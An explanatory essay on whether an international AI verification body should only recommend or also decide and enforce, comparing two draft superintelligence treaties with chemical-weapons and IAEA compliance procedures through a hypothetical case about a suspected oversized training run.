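# Should an International AI Verification Body Recommend or Enforce?

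## What a verification body does, and where its powers divide

An international AI verification body would check whether states keep an agreement to limit dangerous AI development. No such body exists yet, but proposals usually model it on the treaty organisations for chemical weapons and nuclear material. These have a technical secretariat, a permanent expert staff led by a Director-General, which inspects, analyses and reports. They also have political organs, such as an executive council or a conference of all parties, in which government representatives vote. The dispute over an AI body is largely about what the staff may decide alone, what needs a vote, and who acts against a state that breaks the rules.

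Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments under an agreement. The AI literature defines it a little more loosely. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board's independent scientists that does not state the UN's own position, describes it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean that nations can detect non-compliance, and they want detection to be reliable and to come before the violator has gained a meaningful lead. Neither definition specifies who does the detecting or who decides whether a finding counts as a violation. Wasil and colleagues leave the powers of the institution to future work.

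A verification body's work can be split into five tasks: collecting data, inspecting sites, stating the facts, judging compliance, and enforcing it. A treaty can assign each task to a different institution.

### One suspected training run

In a hypothetical case, a treaty forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP without a licence and requires every party to declare its large data centres. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training a model; Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25.) Norland is a party to the treaty, and its neighbour Sundmark suspects that an undeclared, windowless building there houses a prohibited run.

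Wasil and colleagues list five ways for a state to collect data on another without its consent: satellite and infrared imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. The suspicion about Norland comes from two of these. Sundmark has seen cooling units on satellite images, and customs figures show Norland importing far more AI chips than its declared sites could use. Norland could have hidden such evidence by burying the building, pumping the heat into a lake or buying the chips through shell companies. Individual states hold most of the power to collect data because they run the intelligence services and keep the customs records, but a secretariat can collect some too. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, routinely use satellite imagery to evaluate what states tell them. An AI treaty would have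 to specify whether its staff may do the same on their own initiative, whether they may accept a tip from Sundmark's spies, and whether either step needs a vote.

Inspection is harder because someone has to let the inspectors in. Norland might have consented in advance by signing the treaty, or it might have to consent at the time of the inspection. The Director-General could order the inspection, or the executive council could vote for it. As another party to the treaty, Sundmark could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The UN Security Council could demand access, because it can bind every UN member. Under party-run verification, where states inspect each other without an international inspectorate, Sundmark would send its own inspectors. Once inside, the team can count chips, interview engineers and read training records, but counting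 chips does not reveal what they computed. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorised run, and such logs require an earlier agreement about hardware.

Suppose there are no logs. The inspectors find a power supply of 100 megawatts and records showing that the site ran flat out for 50 days (4.32 × 10^6 seconds). If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1,400 watts, the building holds about 71,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity, the total is

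71,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 4.32 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is over the limit. But the 40% is a guess. At 20% the total drops to about 0.6 × 10^26, and Norland is in the clear; at 50% it is about 1.5 × 10^26. A similar power record would also fit a site that trained nothing and spent the 50 days running a finished model for its users.

Stating the facts means writing all this down, including the range and the uncertainty. Staff are the obvious people to do it, since a vote of ambassadors would probably add little to an estimate of chip utilisation. Governments can still take part, for example if a council must approve the report before publication or if Norland may comment on the draft. In a system run by the parties themselves, the two capitals may each write their own report.

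Judging compliance requires interpreting the treaty. Norland replies that it trained four separate models, each well under the limit. Someone now has to decide whether four related runs count as one, how much certainty is enough, and whether the missing declaration was a clerical error or concealment. A finding of non-compliance is a formal conclusion that a state has broken its obligations. The Director-General could issue it, or a council could vote on it, as governments do in the chemical and nuclear regimes. The Security Council and the government of Sundmark could each draw their own conclusions, whatever the treaty body decides. The undeclared building is easier to judge, because omitting it from the declaration was a breach regardless of the FLOP estimate.

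Enforcement covers any measure that penalises the violator or stops the violation, from loss of treaty rights to sanctions and force. The staff could do little of this. At most, a treaty might let the Director-General issue an interim order, which is a temporary binding instruction, such as to halt the run, that lapses unless a political organ confirms it. The council could suspend Norland's voting rights. The case must be referred to the Security Council for sanctions that bind every country or for authorised force, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution there. Sundmark can stop selling chips to Norland without anyone's approval.

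AI hardware could change this order. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body of a large training run, and the company supplying the computing power checks the notice before granting access. The board also describes future chips that could enforce a rule on the computation itself. Either arrangement might prevent Norland's run from starting, without a council ever meeting. Much of the power to enforce would then lie with the people who write the rule into the chip or the contract and can change it later.

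### Recommending, binding and compelling

A recommendation is a proposal or report with no legal effect until another organ or a state adopts it. A binding decision is one that the treaty requires the parties to obey. Whether a decision is legally binding is a separate question from whether anyone has the power to make a state obey it. People often confuse the two, as though a body that "has teeth" must have both the legal authority to bind states and the power to compel them.

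The standard example is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment against the United States. The court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours, and that it owed reparations. The UN Charter made the judgment binding on the United States, and it lets the winning party turn to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua did so, but the United States vetoed the resolution, and nobody enforced the judgment, although it remained binding.

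Conversely, a state can seriously harm another without a binding decision. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No AI treaty existed for China to break, so this was not enforcement in the sense used above. But a major power could use the same tool to punish a treaty violation, with or without a finding from an international body.

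Suppose the Director-General recommends that Norland halt the run. Norland can decline without breaking any rule. If the Director-General instead has the authority to order the halt and does so, Norland can still continue, because nobody cuts the power in either case. But continuing would then be a new breach, and a fairly easy one to prove, since inspectors can see whether the building is still drawing 100 megawatts.

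The three main positions on how to design the body address two different questions. The first two disagree about whether the secretariat's technical decisions should be legally binding or only recommendations. The third, that enforcement should be left to the major powers, concerns who can compel a state, and it is compatible with either of the others. Someone can consistently want the Director-General's inspection orders to be binding and believe that only Washington or Beijing could punish a state for refusing them.

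### What an inspector could check

An inspector cannot determine whether a model is dangerous by examining its inner workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier systems are inadequate for verifying them to another party, so it focuses mainly on computing power. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of computing power, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The machines fill large buildings, and an inspector can measure them. Chips are also physical objects, so a government can withhold them in a way that it cannot withhold an algorithm.

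The table sets out four objects of inspection, with methods and difficulties that Wasil and colleagues and the UN Scientific Advisory Board describe.

| Object | What an inspector could establish | What gets in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Numbers made, shipped and installed, from factory inspections, customs records and location tracking | Smuggling, home-made chips, use of older chips |
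| Data centres | Location, size and power draw | Underground sites, sites inside power plants, computing spread over many small sites |
| Training computation | A rough FLOP total from energy use; more detail if chips keep logs | Power meters cannot show what the chips computed |
| Model evaluations | Whether the developer ran the agreed safety tests, and the results | Requires access to a model that the developer wants to keep secret |

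The secrecy problem in the last row has a partial remedy. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test questions, and both agree on code that each can read. Special hardware runs the code and releases only the final result. Recent chips already support some of this, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board does not expect the confidentiality to hold against every state-level attacker. Expert estimates for the more ambitious mechanisms, which are built into chips and meant to work between rival states, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on audits, self-reporting and counting.

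Companies, rather than governments, hold most of what an inspector would want to examine. Training records, test results and models are largely on company servers. Only a few firms have the computing power, money and tools to build frontier AI, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. This helps a verification body, because it would need the cooperation of only a small number of firms. But a treaty binds states, so an inspector's right to enter a company's data centre depends on the host state's own law, and the state must be willing to use that law against a firm it may regard as a national asset. A developer can also rent computing power in another jurisdiction, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists as a way to avoid checks that depend on tracing hardware.

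Some of the tracking may arrive without a treaty. In December 2026, members of the US Congress were trying to add to the annual defence bill a requirement that advanced chips licensed for export carry location tracking, along with limits on Chinese firms' use of restricted chips through cloud services, according to *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. If that passes, one government's rule would produce data that an international inspectorate would want, and the treaty's drafters would have to bargain for it.

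### What exists today

No existing international AI institution has the power to inspect. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 expert members, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet for discussion. The panel assesses published evidence and writes reports that do not prescribe policy. Neither body can demand access to a data centre or require a company to hand over documents.

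China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. As Premier Li Qiang presented it, the organisation would promote cooperation and wider access to AI; the proposal did not include an inspectorate. Earlier, in May 2023, OpenAI's leaders had called for an agency like the IAEA for the most capable systems, with authority to inspect and to require audits. A UN advisory body considered an international AI agency in 2024 and did not recommend one, but said that an institution with powers of verification and enforcement might be needed later if the risks became more serious.

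The most active diplomacy is between the United States and China, and trade officials conduct it. Envoys from the two countries met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 the two governments held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and Beijing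 calls it AI. Both include exchanging views on risks and benefits, but neither quoted passage mentions limits on development or checks on compliance.

On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Of the five acts, the channel therefore covers only data collection, and only the data that the state with the incident chooses to send.

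Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. An inspector would therefore have no text to measure conduct against. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but press coverage into early December leaves it unclear whether the meeting went ahead.

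An international inspectorate seems further off than any of this. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

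## Who proposes, approves and vetoes in two draft AI treaties

Two draft treaties from late 2025 describe institutions in enough detail to show how they would divide power between technical staff and governments. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would set up a coalition of states led by the United States and China.

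The book's treaty and the coalition agreement ban the same things. No one may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers must report runs above 10^22 FLOP before they start, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the one in the Norland example, and it is also below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Much of the wording in the two texts is identical, and they differ mostly in who decides. Neither text comes from a government, and their authors call the numbers guesses.

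### The organs

The book's treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. The agency's structure and the organs' names come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Every party has one vote in the Conference, which meets at least once a year. The Conference sets overall policy, adopts the budget and considers compliance matters that the Executive Council reports to it. The Council's 15 members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that the Conference elects for two-year terms, taking geography into account. The Council oversees the third organ, the Technical Secretariat, and approves its recommendations.

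The five permanent members keep their seats but lose the veto they have at the UN. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the ten elected members could pass a measure that all five permanent members opposed. The five could not prevent a meeting by staying away, because the quorum is two-thirds of the Council, and the ten elected members are enough to meet it. Appointing a Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, which the ten could also reach without the five.

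It is hard to imagine the United States or China ratifying this. The paper defends the reserved seats by arguing that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have floundered from the start without those five states as central partners. (France and China did not join it until 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect.) But the paper concedes that giving an international organisation so much authority may not be politically viable for governments.

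The coalition agreement has no Conference. Its Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General and oversees a technical secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body. The Council's own initiatives require consensus, and each member can veto the Technical Body's actions. All other parties accept the same limits on training but have no vote. The Council may invite some of them to its deliberations, where they can speak and see sensitive information. Only Council members fund the regular budget, whereas under the book's treaty every party pays, on a scale derived from the UN's.

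### Who acts under Articles III and IV

In both texts, Article III sets out the organs and their votes, and Article IV covers training runs. Both councils also approve challenge inspections. The table lists the other main powers.

| Power | Book's treaty | Coalition agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary change to technical rules | Secretariat proposes, Council majority approves | Technical Body proposes, either Council member can block |
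| Emergency change to a threshold | Director-General alone for 30 days, then a Council majority | Director-General alone for 30 days, then both members |
| Run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Agency reviews; 30 days of silence counts as approval | A US and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing |
| Order to pause a run | Agency | Technical Body, subject to either member's veto |
| Exemption from the limits | Two-thirds of the Council, if the Director-General considers the activity safe | Technical Body, subject to either member's veto |
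| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds of the Council | Both members |

**Rule changes.** The power to change a threshold matters more in an AI treaty than in most others, because a fixed computation limit allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP left unchanged for two years would allow models that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving by itself. Both drafts restrict AI research to slow this progress, but their drafters expect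 some to continue.

Normally the Director-General proposes a change and the Council decides on it. Under the book's treaty, a change to the details in an annex, such as the exact definition of an AI chip, also needs adoption by the Conference on the Council's recommendation. The emergency power lets the Director-General skip these steps and immediately change three kinds of rule if inaction poses a security risk: the training thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that parties must declare (at first, anything above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips), and the boundary of forbidden research. Neither version of Article III specifies who judges the risk, so presumably the Director-General does.

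**Approving a run.** Suppose a group of hospitals in Sundmark wants to train a diagnostic model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would keep 16 H100s busy for about five weeks. Under the book's treaty, Sundmark sends the agency the training code and an estimate of the computation, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the hospitals can start. The agency can extend this deadline any number of times, but Sundmark can appeal excessive delays to the Director-General or the Council.

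It is less clear whether the agency can refuse a run on the grounds that it is dangerous. The only ground for denial in Article IV is insufficient access to data. The draft's notes say that runs in this band must be reported but don't need approval, which doesn't fit well with the article's rule on when silence counts as approval. A government negotiating this text would want to know whether it creates a notification system or a licensing system.

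The coalition agreement is a licensing system. A US inspector and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the training site and approve the run in writing before it starts. They also check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist that the Technical Body maintains. Either inspector can withhold approval or demand changes. So if Beijing is in a trade dispute with Sundmark, the Chinese inspector can refuse to sign, and Article IV provides no appeal. The inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, but the Technical Body shares information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing. Under the book's treaty, the agency keeps such information to itself unless it finds a violation, and then gives every party enough to judge the matter independently.

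**Pausing a run.** Both texts allow an order to pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body that ordered it considers the run safe to continue. The order is binding and has no expiry date, which makes it stronger than an interim order. In the book's treaty, it is also a way around the thirty-day limit. A Director-General who could not get a lower threshold past the Council might instead pause all runs above that threshold as a class, if monitoring had found something worrying. Article IV gives this power to the agency without naming an organ, but specifies a Council vote for exemptions, so the natural reading is that the staff can issue a pause alone.

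The veto closes this route in the coalition agreement, but it also limits China's control over American runs. The Chinese inspector has to sign before a run starts, so China can prevent it from starting, but China cannot keep the run paused once it is under way, because the United States can veto the Technical Body's order. China could perhaps make its signature conditional on a right to stop the run later, since inspectors may require modifications. Without such a condition, its control is weakest during the run, when worrying behaviour would show up.

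**Exemptions.** Exemptions can allow runs above 10^24 FLOP, and candidates include self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations. The book's treaty requires ten votes for an exemption if all 15 members take part. This needs reconciling with Article III, which requires only a majority for everything except appointing or recalling the Director-General. The coalition agreement gives staff more initiative on exemptions. Its Technical Body can grant one without a vote, and it stands unless Washington or Beijing objects.

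Both treaties give the Director-General a four-year term, renewable once. Under the book's treaty, it takes six members of a full Council to block a recall, while under the coalition agreement a single member can do so because the Council decides recalls by consensus. China could not remove a Director-General it came to regard as an ally of the United States, but it could veto one decision after another. Either power could also refuse every candidate and leave the post empty, and Article III makes no provision for a vacancy.

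### "Recommendations" or "decisions"

The coalition agreement describes the Technical Body's output in two incompatible ways. One paragraph of Article III lets the Council veto the body's "recommendations", and the next lets each Council member veto its "decisions". Governments can ignore a recommendation, so a veto over one is hardly needed, whereas a decision takes effect unless someone stops it.

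Whether the Technical Body recommends or decides determines what happens when a government does nothing. Suppose it adds a new technique to the whitelist, China has no objection, and the United States is undecided. If the addition is a recommendation, developers cannot use the technique until the United States agrees. If it is a decision, they can use it immediately, and the United States has to act to stop them. Governments are often slow or divided, so this default would probably determine the outcome in many cases.

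The evidence is mixed on whether the Technical Body recommends or decides. Article III has the Director-General "propose" changes to technical definitions, which sounds like recommending. But the notes on the article present it as an advantage that the Technical Body can decide quickly, subject to a veto, which only makes sense if its decisions take effect before any veto. The best reading is probably that changes to the rules are recommendations, while acts under the rules, such as pause orders and exemptions, are decisions. The whitelist doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a rule that the Technical Body maintains itself.

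Even on that reading, the United States could let a pause order stand for three weeks and then cancel it, because Article III sets no deadline for a veto. A drafter could fix most of this in two sentences, one listing which acts take effect immediately and the other giving Council members a set number of days to object.

### A threshold lowered overnight

Now suppose the training limit is 10^24 FLOP and Norland has properly declared a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so Norland's run should take a little over nine days. On the fourth day, the Director-General learns of a training method that gets the same capability from a third of the computation, decides that waiting would be a security risk, and lowers the limit to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Norland's run has already used about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which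 is over the new limit.

Both texts, read literally, require Norland to stop. A party that discovers a run above the threshold must report and halt it, and neither Article IV makes an exception for runs that were lawful when they began. The new limit then stays in force for thirty days.

Under the book's treaty, the Council tries for consensus. If it has none after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members "present and voting". Confirmation takes 8 votes if all 15 members vote, and 6 if only the quorum of 10 attends and votes. If abstainers count as not voting, as they do in the UN General Assembly, 4 votes would be enough when three of those ten abstain. In the authors' notes, however, the requirement is a simple majority of Council members, which would mean 8 votes regardless of attendance. A real treaty would have to settle which majority is required, since a limit on AI training worldwide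 could depend on it.

The quorum also gives opponents who would lose a vote an incentive to stay away. Suppose nine members support the lower limit and six oppose it. If everyone attends, the limit survives by nine votes to six. If the six stay away, the nine who remain are too few to hold a vote, and the limit lapses on day thirty. This happens because the quorum is high and the change ends if the Council does not act. Drafters could avoid the problem by lowering the quorum for this kind of vote or by letting the change stand until a majority rejects it, though the second option would give the Director-General considerably more power.

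Under the coalition agreement, both members must confirm the Director-General's emergency change. If either refuses or doesn't answer, the limit returns to 10^24 after thirty days. A refusal doesn't seem to end the change any sooner, because the paragraph on emergency changes provides that they remain in effect for thirty days and mentions the veto only in connection with what happens afterwards. The agreement could also be read to include emergency changes among the "decisions" that each member can veto, which would let Washington cancel one on the second day. But an emergency power that either government could cancel immediately would be of little use.

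The end of the thirty days does not fully restore Norland's position. A run halted for exceeding the threshold may resume only with the approval of the agency or the Technical Body, and neither text makes an exception for a threshold that has since lapsed. Neither Article III prevents the Director-General from making the same change again on day thirty-one. The book's Council could respond by recalling the Director-General with a two-thirds vote. Washington could not recall the Director-General without Beijing, and would have to rely on its veto.

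It is also unclear whether 3 × 10^23 is a technical number. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union argued in early 1963 over how many on-site inspections a year a complete nuclear test ban should allow. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Moscow offered three inspections and Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty that government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

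The Director-General's threshold involves both kinds of judgement. Experts can measure whether a new method cuts the computation by a factor of three, but how capable a model the world should tolerate is a choice about risk. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Thirty days is a reasonable compromise on this view, since the staff can act on the measurement while governments decide whether to accept the risk. The book's treaty also suggests separate procedures for each definition, based on how much depends on it and how quickly technology could overtake it.

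### Why the design changed

In their notes on Article III, Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council without mentioning the earlier draft, the book's treaty. But the notes to that treaty had already suggested centralising only the functions that must be centralised, and possibly starting with just the United States and China. Under this narrow arrangement, each side would give up the least autonomy and secrecy. The coalition agreement adopts both ideas, in places with nearly the same words.

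Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, which lead in AI, and that the Council's membership should reflect this. They expect each country to want to verify the other's compliance independently, and their agreement leaves existing intelligence work untouched. They cite as precedent the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which left verification to the parties. They also argue that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. This is a good answer to the main weakness of the book's treaty, in which ten elected members can outvote all five permanent ones.

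Their remaining argument, that an agreement is more responsive when fewer parties must consent to a change, is less convincing. Two governments can meet faster than fifteen, but the book's Council can act even if seven members object, while a single objection blocks the coalition's. These two governments used different names for the technology even when announcing their AI dialogue.

Adding members to the Council would make the problem worse because, as the draft stands, each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to admit other states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI development, and they leave the choice to negotiation. If each member independently approved nine proposals in ten, a two-member Council would pass 81% of them and a five-member Council 59%. These figures are only illustrative because governments do not decide independently. The Council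 would pass more proposals if its members were allies who voted together, and fewer if they were rivals who voted against each other.

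## The case for a secretariat that only recommends

Both draft AI treaties let the Director-General lower a training limit before any government has voted on it. A secretariat that only recommends would not have this power. Its staff would inspect data centres, estimate the size of training runs and propose limits, but governments would decide what to do with the results.

*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) defends this division of labour in the nuclear field. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, examined the eight cases in which IAEA staff had reported a state to the agency's Board of Governors for violating its inspection agreement. He concluded that the staff must protect their reputation as neutral technical experts, and that the Board, made up of governments, must take responsibility for declaring a state non-compliant.

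This reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. If the inspectors in Norland could also cut off its chip supply, Norland could dismiss their FLOP estimate as part of a prosecution. Inspectors who can only report have less reason to want a particular answer. Sanctions can also hurt bystanders or escalate a conflict, so governments should decide whether to impose them, since governments, unlike inspectors, have to answer for the results, at least in principle.

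Supporters also expect states to admit inspectors more readily when the inspectors cannot punish them. Arms control treaties cover monitoring in detail but include very little on what happens to violators. Findlay's explanation is that governments know any procedure they write for others could one day apply to them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) doesn't mention non-compliance, yet most of its members accept fairly intrusive inspections. This fits the supporters' claim but is only indirect evidence, because nobody has offered the same states a choice between inspectors who can punish and those who can't. States also resist inspections because they fear spying, and removing the power to punish would not change that fear.

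### The chemical and nuclear models

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* gives the Technical Secretariat a duty to report and almost no power to decide. Suppose an AI treaty copied these rules and its inspectors couldn't explain Norland's undeclared building. They would first have to consult Norland. If that didn't settle the matter, they would have to inform the Executive Council of any remaining "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance", even if they hadn't concluded that Norland cheated.

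The Council has 41 members, whom the Conference of all parties elects for two-year terms. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and some of these normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries. No state has a permanent seat or a veto. The Council talks to Norland and can ask it to fix the problem by a set date. Most decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, which is 28 votes, so 14 governments can block a decision by voting against it, abstaining or being absent.

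If Norland misses the deadline, the Executive Council can recommend that the Conference act. Under *Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference may then restrict or suspend Norland's rights under the treaty until it complies. For activities that could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the parties but cannot order them. It must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and the Executive Council can do this directly if the case is also urgent. So even the governments, voting together, mostly recommend. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the convention with clearly defining what each organ does.

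Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow the organisation that implements it to expel a member, although Wasil (2024) writes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that it can. The rule is probably sensible, because an expelled state would no longer have any obligations to the inspectors.

*Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of the AI treaty from the book *If Anyone Builds It*, borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention's system but speeds it up. A state has ten days to answer a request for clarification under the convention and five under the AI treaty, and the article suggests that even five may be too many.

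The nuclear rules are older and take up one paragraph, Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who must pass their report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may suspend assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. A persistent violator can also lose its membership rights, but only if the Board recommends this and two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference agree.

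Most Board decisions need only a majority of the members who vote. In 2011, 17 of the 35 governments voted to find Syria in non-compliance, six voted against and eleven abstained, so the resolution passed. Under the chemical convention's rule, it would have needed 24 votes.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the IAEA simply provides information to the Security Council and member states. This slightly understates the Board's powers. The drafters of Article XII.C were thinking of projects in which the agency itself supplied fuel and equipment, so taking these back would have been a real penalty. That penalty matters little to a state that built its programme without help. According to Findlay, the Board has also tended to avoid these penalties because the state might retaliate by leaving the agency, and perhaps the NPT.

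Practice has moved away from the Statute's wording. Read literally, Article XII.C requires the Board to report a violation to the Security Council once it agrees with inspectors that one occurred. But the inspection agreements that states sign under the NPT provide only that the Board "may" report a state if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. In 2003, the IAEA's lawyers concluded that the Board could choose whether to report a case to the Security Council, even after finding non-compliance.

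Whether the agency can verify compliance would be a good test for an AI treaty. Inspectors in Norland may never be able to prove what 71,000 chips computed, but they can establish that Norland has not given them enough records to rule out a prohibited run. The staff could report this, and the council could act on it, without either claiming that Norland broke the treaty.

### How much doubt to accept

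The best argument for leaving judgement to governments is that measurement rarely removes all doubt, and how much doubt to accept is a political choice. In the test-ban talks of 1963, for example, War on the Rocks recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington demanded seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, but the number mattered because each inspection provided both some assurance and an opportunity for espionage.

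Some invented figures show what experts could and couldn't contribute. Suppose seismographs record 50 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that might be either earthquakes or tests, and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors visit three of the 50 sites at random, the chance that they find at least one test is

1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48) ≈ 28%.

With seven visits, the chance of exposure is about 55%. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. A seismologist can calculate both percentages, and better instruments might reduce the 50 ambiguous tremors to 20. But Washington would still have to decide whether a 28% chance of exposure is enough to deter Moscow, and Moscow would have to decide whether a treaty is worth four more visits by foreign officers.

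Norland poses the same problem. The inspectors' estimate ran from about 0.6 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the limit was 10^26. Suppose they put the chance of a violation at 60%. Sundmark, which fears a dangerous model in a neighbouring country, might want to act at 30%. A government with large data centres, which might face a similar accusation next year, might want to wait until the chance reached 90%. The two governments could therefore vote differently even if both accepted the inspectors' figure.

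Governments could make this choice in advance. War on the Rocks sketches a US-Chinese agreement under which a jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are, which would reduce bargaining during a crisis. However, Findlay doubts that careful definitions can settle the ambiguous cases that cause trouble, and the nuclear regime still has no agreed definition of non-compliance.

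The choice may also not be permanent. War on the Rocks points out that better analytic tools would detect more violations but also extract more secrets from the same data, such as how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. A state that accepted a level of monitoring might find it too revealing a few years later, even if inspectors still collect the same data.

There is also a dispute about which governments should decide. In 2009, the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament recommended that the IAEA confine itself essentially to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. Findlay calls this ill-judged because the governments on the IAEA's Board know nuclear inspections better than their colleagues in New York do, and because the Security Council usually responds by asking the IAEA for more inspections and reports.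 He seems right, because if accepting doubt is a political choice, the politicians making it should at least be able to follow the evidence.

This argument shows only that governments should set the acceptable level of doubt, not that they have to vote on every case. If they agreed on, say, 60%, the staff could apply that figure themselves and make binding decisions. Someone who wants the staff only to recommend needs a further reason, such as Findlay's view that every case so far has been too unusual for a rule written in advance.

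### Can governments bury a finding?

One objection is that governments will ignore or suppress findings they dislike. Norland may have allies on the council, and other members may want to trade with it. Supporters of a secretariat that only recommends reply that it should be required to report and publish its findings, and that no vote should be able to block the report.

Both existing regimes already contain a duty to report. The Director-General of the chemical weapons organisation doesn't need permission to tell the Executive Council about an unresolved doubt. But the duty extends only to the Council, which decides separately whether to inform every party, so 14 of its members could in principle keep a formal report from the roughly 150 states outside it. The IAEA's Board has to tell the Security Council only about non-compliance that the Board itself has found. An AI treaty could fix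 this by requiring the staff to send their report to all parties at the same time and to publish it after a set number of days, with commercial and military secrets removed.

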